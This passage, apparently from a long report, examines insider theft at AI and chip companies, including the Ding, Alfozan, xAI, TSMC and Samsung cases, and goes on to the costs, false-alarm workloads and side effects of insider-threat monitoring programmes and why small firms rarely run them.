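It remains disputed whether anyone used the files. Lyons told senators that Ding had advertised the stolen designs to investors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The document Ding sent to the chat group only partly supports Lyons, because it includes a promise to copy Google's platform but doesn't mention stolen files. In another case, the engineer Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom before he left and consulted them at a start-up based in China. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

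Ding's proven connections were to Chinese technology companies, not to the state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A security team that searched only for contact with foreign officials might have cleared him, while one that asked about any second job would have had a better chance of catching him. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later called the theft itself systematic and brazen.

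### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, as an engineer on its product team in July 2025. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta for five years. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. The evidence below comes mostly from the prosecutors' complaint, and no jury has tested it.

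Between 17 August and 16 September 2026, he allegedly asked an AI productivity tool where OpenAI staff met outside partners and for a list of that day's meetings in one room, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. In September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate a recorder. Security cameras filmed him that month near an executive conference room he had no authority to use, eight times according to Kikar HaShabbat and nearly a dozen according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

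OpenAI's security team found the recorder behind the room's television on 30 September. The company believes it had been there since about 28 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Executives used the room for leadership meetings and to brief government officials. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. He left a bag in another room that day, and staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI fired him.

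OpenAI handled this better than Google handled Ding's December upload. OpenAI had physical evidence and used the next few days to collect more, whereas Google questioned Ding before searching his history. But waiting is easier when the threat is a recorder, because staff can meet somewhere else. A company that suspects someone is still copying model weights would have to cut off access at once, even if that warned the thief.

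OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device, work out where it had come from and identify the employee who had planted it, but it hasn't explained how. The models may have searched the tool's logs for people who had asked about the room, which would have taken a human much longer. But the later camera footage and the bag would have pointed to Alfozan anyway, and the company has an interest in advertising what its models can do, so its account is weak evidence for how much AI adds to an investigation.

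The employer could have noticed the questions about meeting rooms about six weeks before anyone found the recorder, but they don't appear to have raised an alarm. Most employees who ask how many people a room holds are planning a meeting, so an alert limited to people who ask about meetings in rooms they aren't allowed to book would produce fewer false alarms. It would be simpler still for the tool to withhold executives' calendars from staff who can't see them elsewhere, which would protect the information whether or not anyone read an alert. The chatbot questions were more incriminating, but an employer can't ordinarily see an account belonging to an employee's wife.

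OpenAI also said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, the alleged target. Investigators recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. Someone could still have listened in, because some of the chatbot questions were about remote access. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but the basic model was on sale at Amazon for $24.

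Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). He is listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, and he said on a podcast that he hoped eventually to go home and work in technology there. Many immigrants have such plans, and they are not evidence of spying. But a company should ask every employee to disclose ties like his position at the firm, because a venture investor can profit from knowing an AI company's plans.

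The dispute over his family's plane tickets shows how hard it is to interpret foreign ties. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had bought. His lawyers said the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. The purchase could be government support, a relative's help in an emergency, or both.

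In October, a judge ordered Alfozan held because he might flee. Prosecutors had cited the case of two former Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi officials. One of the employees left the country before being charged. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, the day he was due to be interviewed for American citizenship. The same judge later released him on a $1 million bond, and his trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

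A screen for Saudi citizens would have flagged him, but a company would have needed to think of Saudi Arabia beforehand.

### Four other cases

Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that he copied confidential files on 25 July, resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and tried to hide the copying. xAI said that it discovered this on 11 August by reviewing its logs, and that when its representatives met him, he admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but such an order only keeps things as they are while a case continues and is not a finding that he stole anything.

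If xAI's dates are right, Li's alleged theft fits the usual pattern of copying just before leaving. A review on the day he resigned could have found it about two weeks earlier. xAI also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of its shares, but that alone is a poor warning sign, because employees of successful start-ups sell shares for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house. Li's nationality has little to do with the allegation, which concerns a move from one American company to another.

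The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said in August 2025 that its routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees that month over secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process. They alleged that one of the three had moved to the local arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and had started asking former colleagues in late 2023 for information that would help the company win TSMC's business.

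TSMC had closed the engineer's account when he left, but he still knew people whose accounts worked. An exit interview does little about this, but the company can remind the remaining team that a friend who has left is now an outsider, and that they can report a request from one without embarrassment. A nationality rule would not have helped, because the defendants were local engineers and the company that stood to benefit was Japanese.

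In February 2026 American prosecutors charged two sisters and one sister's husband with stealing secrets about processor security from Google and other technology companies, and alleged that some of the material reached Iran. According to prosecutors, Google's security systems detected in August 2023 that one sister had moved files off the network, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had not shared the information. Prosecutors alleged that members of the group kept copying material, including from another employer, and the arrests came about two and a half years after Google's alert.

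Google had therefore accepted a signed assurance in this case, as it had in Ding's, and prosecutors say both were false. Such a statement can help prove in court that the employee lied, but it doesn't get any files back. The second employer was in an even weaker position, since it may not have known that Google had found anything. Companies often don't warn each other about former employees because they risk a lawsuit if they are wrong.

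All three defendants came from Iran. According to reports, the sister whose transfers Google noticed had become an American citizen, her husband was a permanent resident, and the other sister had a student visa. Screening by birthplace would have flagged all three, but export law would have treated only the student as a foreign person.

The Samsung case took the longest to reach charges. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, over memory-chip technology that allegedly went to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said a researcher had left Samsung in 2016 with handwritten notes on hundreds of manufacturing steps. The charges followed an earlier investigation into another former Samsung employee who had moved to CXMT. Monitoring software would not have recorded the notes, and a screen for foreigners would not have flagged the researcher, who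 was a Korean at a Korean company.

### Who monitors the executives

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. The reports are unverified, as NPR acknowledges of its own coverage in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

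Executives know a company's plans and can often get an exception to its rules, but the security team usually works for them. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, estimated from his own impression, without a survey, that 90% of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of a spy befriending an executive. One solution is for the security chief to report concerns about executives directly to independent board members, who can order an outside investigation without asking the executive concerned.

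### The cases side by side

The table measures the delay from the first known or alleged act to the first discovery that exposed it. In Ding's row, the delay ends with the discovery of his original uploads.

| Case | Legal position | What raised the alarm | Delay | Would a nationality screen have flagged the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft and appealing; acquitted of espionage | A later upload, then news of his investor pitch | About 19 months | Yes, if it covered Chinese citizens |
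| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged; pleaded not guilty | Staff found the recorder | About 2 days after the alleged installation | Only if it covered Saudi or all foreign citizens |
| Li, xAI | Civil allegations | Review of logs after he resigned | 17 days | Unclear |
| TSMC engineers | Charged in August 2025 | Routine monitoring | More than a year | No |
| Google processor secrets | Charged in February 2026 | Google's security systems | Unclear | All three by birthplace, one under export law |
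| Samsung researcher | Charged in December 2025 | An earlier criminal investigation | Years | No |

Company records or monitoring helped to expose four of the six cases. Logs are therefore useful, but these cases don't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many thieves the same systems missed. They are also consistent with the fraud surveys in which tips uncovered far more cases than software. Google's logs revealed Ding's early uploads only after the company had learned about his pitch from another source.

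The last column leaves out the honest colleagues whom the same screens would have flagged. Six cases are also far too few to estimate how often people of any nationality steal.

The delays in the table are probably also too short, because an insider who began copying files five years ago and is still doing it undetected can't appear there. The table also over-represents people who made a mistake or whose new employer drew attention. If Ding hadn't uploaded the December files or pitched his company at a conference, Google might never have looked at what he had done in 2022.

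A company may also find a theft and keep it secret. Lyons told the Senate that listed companies often do this to protect their share price or avoid questions about their management. American accounting rules make this easier, because a company has to disclose such a loss only if it is probable and the company can estimate its size. It is very hard to estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor in five years. However, the chipmaker Micron estimated its losses at up to $8.75 billion after employees passed its memory-chip process to a Chinese state-backed company.

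Other companies don't yet know they have lost anything. According to Lyons, years pass between a theft and the first product based on it, and more years pass before the victim notices it is losing sales.

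## What a programme costs to build and keep running

Google held the logs of Linwei Ding's first uploads for about 19 months before anyone read them. Keeping logs is much cheaper than employing people who know what to look for in them. Three specialists at $300,000 each cost $900,000 a year, which is $300 per employee in a firm of 3,000 and $22,500 per employee in a firm of 40.

The salary is realistic. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that most counterintelligence posts at frontier AI companies pay between $200,000 and about $500,000. At those salaries, the same team would cost the 40-person firm $15,000 to $37,500 per employee. A head of security at a large company can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. Experienced people are also scarce. ASML wants applicants for an intelligence post in Taiwan to have at least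 ten years of counterintelligence work, and a small firm looking for the same experience has to compete with ASML and OpenAI.

### Setting it up

A company has to know what it is protecting before it can monitor anything, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) puts this first in its list of good practices. At an AI lab, each team would list its weights, code and unpublished results, along with where the copies are and who needs them. If 60 team leaders in the firm of 3,000 each spent two days on this, the 960 hours would cost $144,000 at $150 an hour (roughly $300,000 a year). The firm of 40 might have three teams and spend $7,200.

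The company then has to connect its logs and decide what should happen when something looks wrong. The law firm Steptoe, advising US defence contractors, lists the work as collecting staff data in one place, choosing what will trigger a review, and training people. It says a contractor may also need a new post and new policies on monitoring and on sharing staff information between departments. Much of this work falls to lawyers and managers and hardly depends on headcount. A monitoring policy for 40 people takes about as long to write as one for 3,000, though the larger firm will need more time if it also has to persuade a German works council.

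The security budget won't show the programme's full cost, because personnel, legal and IT staff also spend time on it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center acknowledges that new security programmes are often difficult to resource, and warns that some organisations settle for a programme in name only. That is an easy mistake to make, because an executive can point to software and written procedures that were bought once, whereas analysts have to be paid every year.

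### Keeping it running

The table gives a rough annual budget for both firms. The salaries cover the three specialists, and the $10 a month for software is an assumption. The price of repeated record checks comes from *Billing Rates & Resources*, the price list of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out background checks for the US government.

| Annual cost | Firm of 3,000 | Firm of 40 |
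|---|---|---|
| Three specialists at $300,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Monitoring software at $10 per employee a month | $360,000 | $4,800 |
| Record checks at $91.80 per employee | $275,400 | $3,672 |
| Total | $1,535,400 | $908,472 |
| Total per employee | $512 | $22,712 |

Specialists account for 59% of the larger firm's bill and 99% of the smaller firm's. Cheaper software would therefore reduce the larger firm's bill but barely change the smaller firm's.

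Storage is too cheap to need its own row. In the DARPA project, software recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day. At that rate, 3,000 people produce 750 million entries in a working year, which fit on a one-terabyte disk if each takes a kilobyte. A lab that also keeps every prompt and answer from its internal models will need more room, and keeping old logs quickly searchable for analysts costs more.

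Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. A reorganisation changes who should be opening which files, and the software theft that MITRE's system missed showed that a new server needs new checks. If one of the three specialists spends a day a week on these updates, the work costs $60,000 a year. A company that skips the updates saves that money but probably won't notice what it has stopped detecting.

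Thorough initial vetting costs far more than repeat checks. The $91.80 pays for automated record checks and following up what they find. A full investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs $5,890, against $455 for a Secret one, according to *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a guide from a job board for people with clearances. DCSA (2025) kept its rates unchanged for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. It says it aims to recover its full costs, so its prices are a fair guide to what such checks cost. An AI lab needs a government sponsor before its staff can get clearances, so it can't simply order these checks. A private investigator may charge a quite different price.

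At the Top Secret price, investigating the 20 people who can copy model weights would cost $117,800. Investigating all 3,000 employees would cost $17.7 million, more than eleven times the firm's annual budget in the table. This cost difference is a strong practical reason to match the checks to the job.

Waiting for the result of a background investigation can cost more than the investigation itself. Early in the 2026 fiscal year, the whole vetting process took 205 days for high-risk cases, against a target of 75. An engineer with a $300,000 salary earns about $168,000 in that time. Most of that isn't wasted if she can do other work while she waits, but a company that hired her only to look after the model weights would be paying her to do nothing.

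### What American defence contractors spend

The best official figures come from contractors that hold classified information. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rule that sets their security duties, estimates that security cost $1.41 billion in 2017 across the 3,658 sites that the government had approved to store classified material. Officials based the estimate on 1,038 responses to a survey of randomly selected sites, and were 95% confident that the true figure was below $1.49 billion.

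Small businesses spent an average of $133,612 per site, and larger ones $864,662. Without a few very large sites, at about $4.8 million each, the average for larger businesses falls to $432,312.

These sums cover all the security that classified work requires, including guards, so an insider-threat programme would account for only part of them. They exclude staff vetting because the government pays for it. Officials also removed extreme answers and assumed that sites that didn't respond were like those that did. Nobody has updated the estimate because the government suspended the survey after 2017 until it could design a better one.

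Even with these reservations, a small contractor's entire security bill was less than half the $300,000 salary of one specialist. These contractors have insider-threat programmes because the rule requires them to, and they can run them cheaply partly because existing staff can take on the duties. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires each contractor to appoint a senior official for the programme, but this can be the person who already runs the site's security. Related companies can also share one programme. A company might therefore want three specialists to defend against a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't need that many to have a programme. The low figure doesn't show that the cheaper programmes work, because the survey covered spending and not the threats contractors caught.

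The Department of Defense also estimated the cost of having staff report foreign travel, a practice AI labs are starting to copy. It expected 483,681 reports a year, each taking half an hour, at a total cost of $16.8 million, or about $35 per report. The cost is trivial for a lab that asks only staff in its most sensitive roles to report.

### The hours that alerts take

The three specialists' workload depends mainly on the software's false-alarm rate. If each alert on an innocent person takes half an hour to clear, the rates discussed earlier have these results in the firm of 3,000:

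| False-alarm rate | Alerts on innocent people in a year | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of people a year | 30 | 15 | $2,250 |
| 0.1% of person-days | 750 | 375 | $56,250 |
| 1.5% of person-days, as in MITRE's test | 11,240 | 5,620 | $843,000 |

Three people work about 6,000 hours a year between them. At MITRE's rate, clearing innocent colleagues would take nearly all of that time, leaving about 380 hours for investigations, retuning, training and everything else. The firm would have to hire more analysts, raise the alert threshold, or let a language model discard alerts that look obviously innocent and accept that it will discard some real threats.

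The few alerts that look serious can take more time than all the others. Say 30 of the 750 alerts in the middle row need a proper investigation, and each takes an investigator, a lawyer and a manager a combined 20 hours. That adds 600 hours, or $90,000, to the 375 hours the analysts spent on a first look at all 750.

The firm of 40, by contrast, would be paying three specialists with too little to do. Even at MITRE's rate, it would get about 150 false alerts a year, which would take 75 hours to clear, or about two weeks of work for one person.

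### Slower research

Security also takes time from people outside the security team. If 500 researchers each lose an hour a week waiting for approval to access code or data, the lab loses 24,000 hours over 48 working weeks. At $150 an hour, that is $3.6 million, four times what the three specialists earn. Some researchers will do useful work while they wait, but others will drop the idea they wanted to try, a loss that timesheets don't record.

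Narrow controls cost much less. If the lab requires approval only from the 20 people who can copy weights, and each of them loses as much as five hours a week, the cost is $720,000. This may protect the weights just as well, but it would not protect research ideas, which are spread among all 500 people.

Openness also has value, though it is harder to measure. Reuters reported in an investigation carried by The Indian Express that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. A researcher used to discussing everything at a university may not want to join a lab where she can't ask the next team what it is doing. Reuters also noted that delays from added security could complicate both companies' plans to sell shares to the public. When OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security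 work in August, it gave up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built.

### Whether monitoring makes staff behave worse

Some research suggests that monitoring can cause the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Stripped of agency* and described the work in a Harvard Business Review article, which EQ Consultants (2022) reprinted.

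The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that the survey can't establish cause. One reason is that companies that already have a theft problem are more likely to install cameras.

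The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. Everyone did a series of tasks, and the researchers told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. All of them then had a chance to cheat, and those who thought they were under surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, which is how the researchers explain the result. People who feel watched may leave it to the watcher to decide what is allowed.

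Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less than those who didn't.

The experiment is good evidence that surveillance can backfire, but weaker evidence about the theft of secrets. Participants who cheated on a task for a stranger risked very little, with no careers or colleagues at stake, while an engineer who copies model weights risks prison. Thiel and colleagues cite studies in which monitoring reduced theft by restaurant workers, who knew what the cameras were looking for and what would happen if they were caught. An alarm on unapproved copies of the weights is more like those cameras, while the experiment tested something closer to the software that one Florida marketing firm uses to take a screenshot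 of everyone's desktop every ten minutes.

This suggests keeping the monitoring narrow and telling staff what it is for. The same article mentions a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. An explanation costs almost nothing, and European law generally requires one anyway.

### Supportive management as a deterrent

A company could also try to give staff fewer reasons to harm it. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), a Carnegie Mellon study, looked at whether staff are less likely to steal or sabotage when they think their employer values them and treats them fairly. The practices it considers include flexible hours, help with personal problems, pay in line with the industry, and supervisors who are attentive to what staff need.

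The researchers first examined three cases in which resentful insiders had deliberately harmed their organisations. They rated each insider from −2 to +2 on three scales: interest in the job, closeness to colleagues, and the feeling that the employer was supportive. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, interest in the job in two, and closeness to colleagues in only one. The other two insiders got on reasonably well with their colleagues, so a manager looking only for loners would have missed them.

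The researchers then surveyed 23 people who worked on insider threats, each at a different organisation. Respondents estimated how often staff committed theft or sabotage by computer, and how supported those staff felt. Organisations with more support had less misconduct, and the relationship was statistically significant. Fairer treatment was also linked to less misconduct, but somewhat more weakly.

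The study is very small, with only 23 respondents. Each respondent estimated both the level of support and the amount of misconduct, so people who thought well of their employer may have rated it favourably on both. Low misconduct might also make managers more relaxed and generous. Moore and colleagues say the result can't be generalised and that they don't know whether the relationship is causal. They also built a computer model in which better support saved money by reducing incidents and investigations, but they call its assumptions arguable, so it illustrates their theory without testing it.

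Decent supervision may still be worthwhile as a security measure, since it costs the security budget nothing and a company has other reasons to treat people well, such as keeping staff from leaving. It should help most with resentful insiders, the only kind in the three cases, and less with people acting under coercion.

### What the surveys of losses count

Companies that sell monitoring software often justify its price with surveys of what insiders cost. The best known, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), puts the average at $19.5 million a year per organisation. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, paid for the study. The company's announcement, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), credits mature programmes and faster containment with reducing losses.

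Ponemon's researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one serious insider incident. The $19.5 million is therefore an average for affected organisations, and a company that applies it to itself is assuming that it will have such an incident too. If only half of all companies had such incidents and the rest lost nothing, the average across all companies would be $9.75 million.

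Malicious insiders also account for only a minority of the money, $4.7 million from an average of 6.3 incidents at $742,125 each. Careless employees account for $10.3 million, and outsiders using stolen passwords for another $4.5 million.

The "cost of insider risk" includes the cost of managing that risk. Ponemon Institute counts monitoring and surveillance among the activities that drive costs, and technology, including software licences, makes up 30% of the total. A company that buys more monitoring software can therefore raise its own measured cost of insider incidents, and the higher figure then appears to justify buying more.

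The figures by size are hard to apply to a small firm. Organisations with fewer than 500 staff reported an average of $8.9 million, or at least $17,800 per employee. Those with more than 75,000 reported an average of $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. A few small firms do lose $8.9 million, but a typical one is unlikely to.

The sponsor of Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) claims on its page for the study that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. At the survey's average of about $770,000 per incident, avoiding seven would save only $5.4 million, so the rest must come from something else. Companies with programmes probably also differ from the others in many ways, including how well they are managed overall, so the comparison could overstate the programmes' effect. It could also understate the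 effect, because companies that monitor their staff discover incidents that others miss.

Ponemon also found that organisations paid $14.2 million a year when containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million when it took more than 90. Faster containment surely helps, but simple incidents are both quicker to contain and cheaper, so working faster probably wouldn't save a company the whole difference.

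Other surveys give much higher figures. IBM put the cost of one malicious insider incident at $4.92 million in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026), more than six times Ponemon's figure. IDC's *The Human Risk in Cybersecurity* cites an estimate from Mimecast, another security company, of $13.1 million per incident and six incidents a month. That comes to $943 million a year for an average organisation, a loss few could survive. A buyer can find a figure to support almost any budget, though all the estimates may have been made honestly, because the surveys define an incident differently.

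### Why stolen weights and designs are hard to price

Ponemon lists seven kinds of loss, and none of them is the value of the stolen secret, though lost revenue might capture part of it. A company whose chip design is stolen still has the design, and may have no downtime and very little to repair. It has lost the advantage of being the only one with the design, and the size of that loss depends on what somebody else does with it.

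A company knows what it spent developing a secret, but that figure doesn't measure what it loses if the secret is stolen. If someone steals the weights of a model that cost $200 million to train, the thief may save up to $200 million, but the lab would have spent that money anyway and doesn't have to train the model again.

Lost profit is a closer measure of the harm to the lab, but estimating it takes several guesses. Suppose the model earns $50 million a month and a rival with a stolen copy takes a tenth of that. The lab loses $30 million if it replaces the model after six months, and $10 million if it replaces it after two. If a foreign military has the copy and never sells anything, the lab loses no revenue, although other people may suffer a great deal.

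Known cases don't show whether a programme is worth its cost. American Superconductor's billion-dollar fall in market value also reflected the loss of its main customer, and Ding's restitution of less than $190,000 doesn't measure the value of what he took. Micron's estimate of up to $8.75 billion is for technology that went to a competitor able to use it.

A programme also can't prevent the whole loss. Discovering a theft after the files have reached a competitor may help the company in court, but the competitor keeps what it has learned from them.

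A company can still work out how large a loss the programme would have to guard against to pay for itself. If the programme lowers the chance of a major theft from 5% a year to 3%, the firm of 3,000, spending $1.5 million a year, breaks even when such a theft would cost it about $75 million. That is believable for a company with a frontier model or a leading chip design. If the programme lowers the chance only to 4.5%, the break-even loss rises to $300 million. The firm of 40 spends $0.9 million a year, so with the larger reduction it breaks even at about $45 million, which may be more than the whole company is worth.

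## Why small firms rarely run one, and what they can do instead

A firm of 40 people would struggle to justify spending $0.9 million a year on an insider-threat programme, and few firms that small appear to have one. But nearly all of that money pays for specialists, and some of the most useful precautions can be taken without them.

### How many small firms monitor their staff

The best figures come from Britain. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the government's technology department had researchers question 2,112 businesses in late 2025. A third of them monitored what users did on their systems, which made this the least common of the 15 precautions on the list. Medium and large businesses were more likely than average to do it. Other answers show how much security varies with size:

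| Share of UK businesses with | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| An outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

A firm with 40 people counts as small, so it probably pays an outside provider but has only about an even chance of having a written policy.

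Monitoring doesn't seem to be spreading. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021* (2021) found that the share of British businesses that monitored users fell from 38% in 2020 to 32% in 2021. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that the share was 30%. Statistics Canada (2024) reported that 22% of Canadian businesses monitored for risky insider behaviour in 2023.

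These figures probably overstate how many firms have an insider-threat programme. A company that only logs which websites people visit can truthfully say it monitors users, but a programme also needs someone to read the alerts and decide what to do about them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of AI start-ups. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said of some smaller companies he had advised that "they just haven't thought about it at all". This is one lawyer's impression from early 2024, before Ding's conviction and the recorder at OpenAI gave founders more reason to think about insider threats.

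### Small contractors that have no choice

American companies that do classified work must run an insider-threat programme, however small they are. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to collect and report information that may point to an insider threat, and to inspect their own programme at least once a year. A senior manager must then certify in writing that the company has corrected any faults. Since one employee can hold several of the security posts, the rule seems to allow the chief executive of a tiny contractor to run the programme, inspect it and certify the inspection.

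Small contractors run insider-threat programmes on modest budgets, but it is much less clear how well those programmes work. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the inspections. Contractors had 1,032 open security weaknesses in September 2025, including 231 for faulty procedures and 204 for faulty training. Both categories include problems with insider-threat programmes, but they also cover much else, and the counts don't separate small firms from large ones.

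DCSA, the agency that inspects these contractors, also had 815 security violations on record during the year. Contractors had reported most of them themselves, and most involved classified information on an unclassified system, which is more often the result of carelessness than theft.

Inspectors can't keep up with the number of sites they oversee. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 sites but carried out 4,634 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, and GAO found that it does less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to. A separate centre oversees about 5,000 sites that hold no classified material themselves. It did about 100 remote reviews that year, and at that rate it would need 50 years to reach them all. It planned 800 to 1,200 for the following year.

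DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year a review is late. If so, programmes get worse when nobody checks them, even at companies that could lose their clearance for it. A start-up that nobody inspects should expect its written programme to get worse at least as fast.

### Why small firms do without

Cost is the explanation with the most data behind it. A 40-person firm would spend far more per employee on the specialists' salaries than a large firm does. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) says background checks may also be too expensive for small companies, though it gives no prices. But the cleared contractors operate without a team of specialists, so cost better explains why a small firm has no such team than why it has no programme at all.

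Theft is also rare. If one employee in 1,000 steals each year, a firm of 40 can expect a thief once in 25 years, and a founder who plans to sell the company in five years has about an 82% chance of never employing one. Suppose the firm ran monitoring software that flagged 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent people a year. It would flag an innocent employee about every two and a half years and a thief about every 28, so nobody at the firm could tell from experience whether it worked.

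The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but DSIT has data on security breaches in general. It found that the median British business put the cost of its most disruptive breach of the year at £0, and even the costliest 5% of cases started at only £4,000. Most of these breaches were phishing (fraudulent messages), not theft by staff. Still, a manager who has had several breaches and lost nothing may well decide that security can wait.

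That would be a mistake if everyone can reach the firm's main secrets. In the lab of 3,000 described earlier, only 20 people could copy the model weights. If thieves are equally common in every job, the lab can expect one of those 20 to turn thief about once in 50 years. If all 40 people at the small firm can copy its weights, it can expect this about once in 25 years, twice as often as the lab despite having far fewer staff.

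Behaviour analytics works badly in a small firm because few people have enough comparable colleagues to establish what is normal. Suppose four engineers do the same kind of work and their daily file counts follow a bell curve. Software that compares one of them with the other three, and raises an alert at three standard deviations above their average, would flag that engineer on about 6% of ordinary days, or 15 working days a year. With a large team to compare against, this would happen about once every three years. This problem is inferred from the statistics. No survey shows that it deters firms, and probably few founders get far enough to discover it.

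A small firm may also have nobody independent to do the monitoring. According to DSIT, the person most responsible for security at a small business was most often a general office manager (26%). At micro businesses it was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% had a specific IT role. These figures are based on respondents' job titles, so they are only a rough guide. But a founder who hired an engineer and needs her to finish a product next month is badly placed to investigate her. An IT administrator may have the technical skill, but he can also read everything and perhaps delete the logs.

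The claim that investors press companies to neglect security rests on testimony. Carlin told Axios that inattention to insiders was worst at venture-backed companies under pressure to launch products quickly. This is plausible, but investors can also press for tighter security. By 2024, Sequoia Capital had encouraged some of its companies to screen staff more closely, and an investor whose stake depends on one model has good reason to ask who can copy it.

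Lyons argues that executives neglect espionage because it "can be a five year problem", while they have to report earnings every quarter. A start-up may not last five years. Charges in the Samsung case came years after the alleged theft, which fits Lyons's description, but a few cases can't establish how long the delay usually is.

Lyons also blames an American accounting standard, ASC 450-20, for hiding losses from theft. He says it requires companies to disclose only losses that are probable and can be estimated. But that is the test for deducting a loss from profits. The standard also requires a note in the accounts if a loss is only reasonably possible, even when the company can't estimate it.

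A simpler reason the theft of a secret may not show up in the accounts is that companies generally record research spending as an expense when they spend the money, so a secret they developed themselves may never appear among their assets. When somebody copies it, the company has nothing to write off, and the accounts don't include future profits that a competitor may take.

This explanation fits listed companies better than small ones. A private American start-up usually doesn't have to publish accounts, so its founder can hide a theft without relying on ASC 450-20. The founder is more likely to worry about the next investor, who will want to know whether anyone else has the technology.

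Fear of publicity and retaliation probably explains why companies don't report thefts better than it explains why they don't look for them. Lyons told senators that a company that reports Chinese theft risks losing customers or supplies in China, and that small and mid-size companies can't afford detection and lawsuits. He said suing a Chinese state-backed company costs millions of dollars over several years and recovers almost nothing, but he gave no figure for detection. A start-up with no customers or suppliers in China has little to fear from such retaliation, though a chip firm may have both. In Britain, only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach reported the worst one to anyone outside the company, but many may have thought a phishing message too trivial to report. Still, a founder who has decided never to report a theft has less reason to pay to find one.

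### Nationality as a cheap substitute

A founder with no analysts might decide not to hire anyone from China. This seems to take little effort, because a nationality or a foreign degree can be found on a CV in a few seconds. There seems to be no survey of how often small firms do this, and employers who reject people for this reason seldom put it in writing. The settlements over citizenship rules described earlier all involved large employers, but officials may be more likely to hear about cases at large firms.

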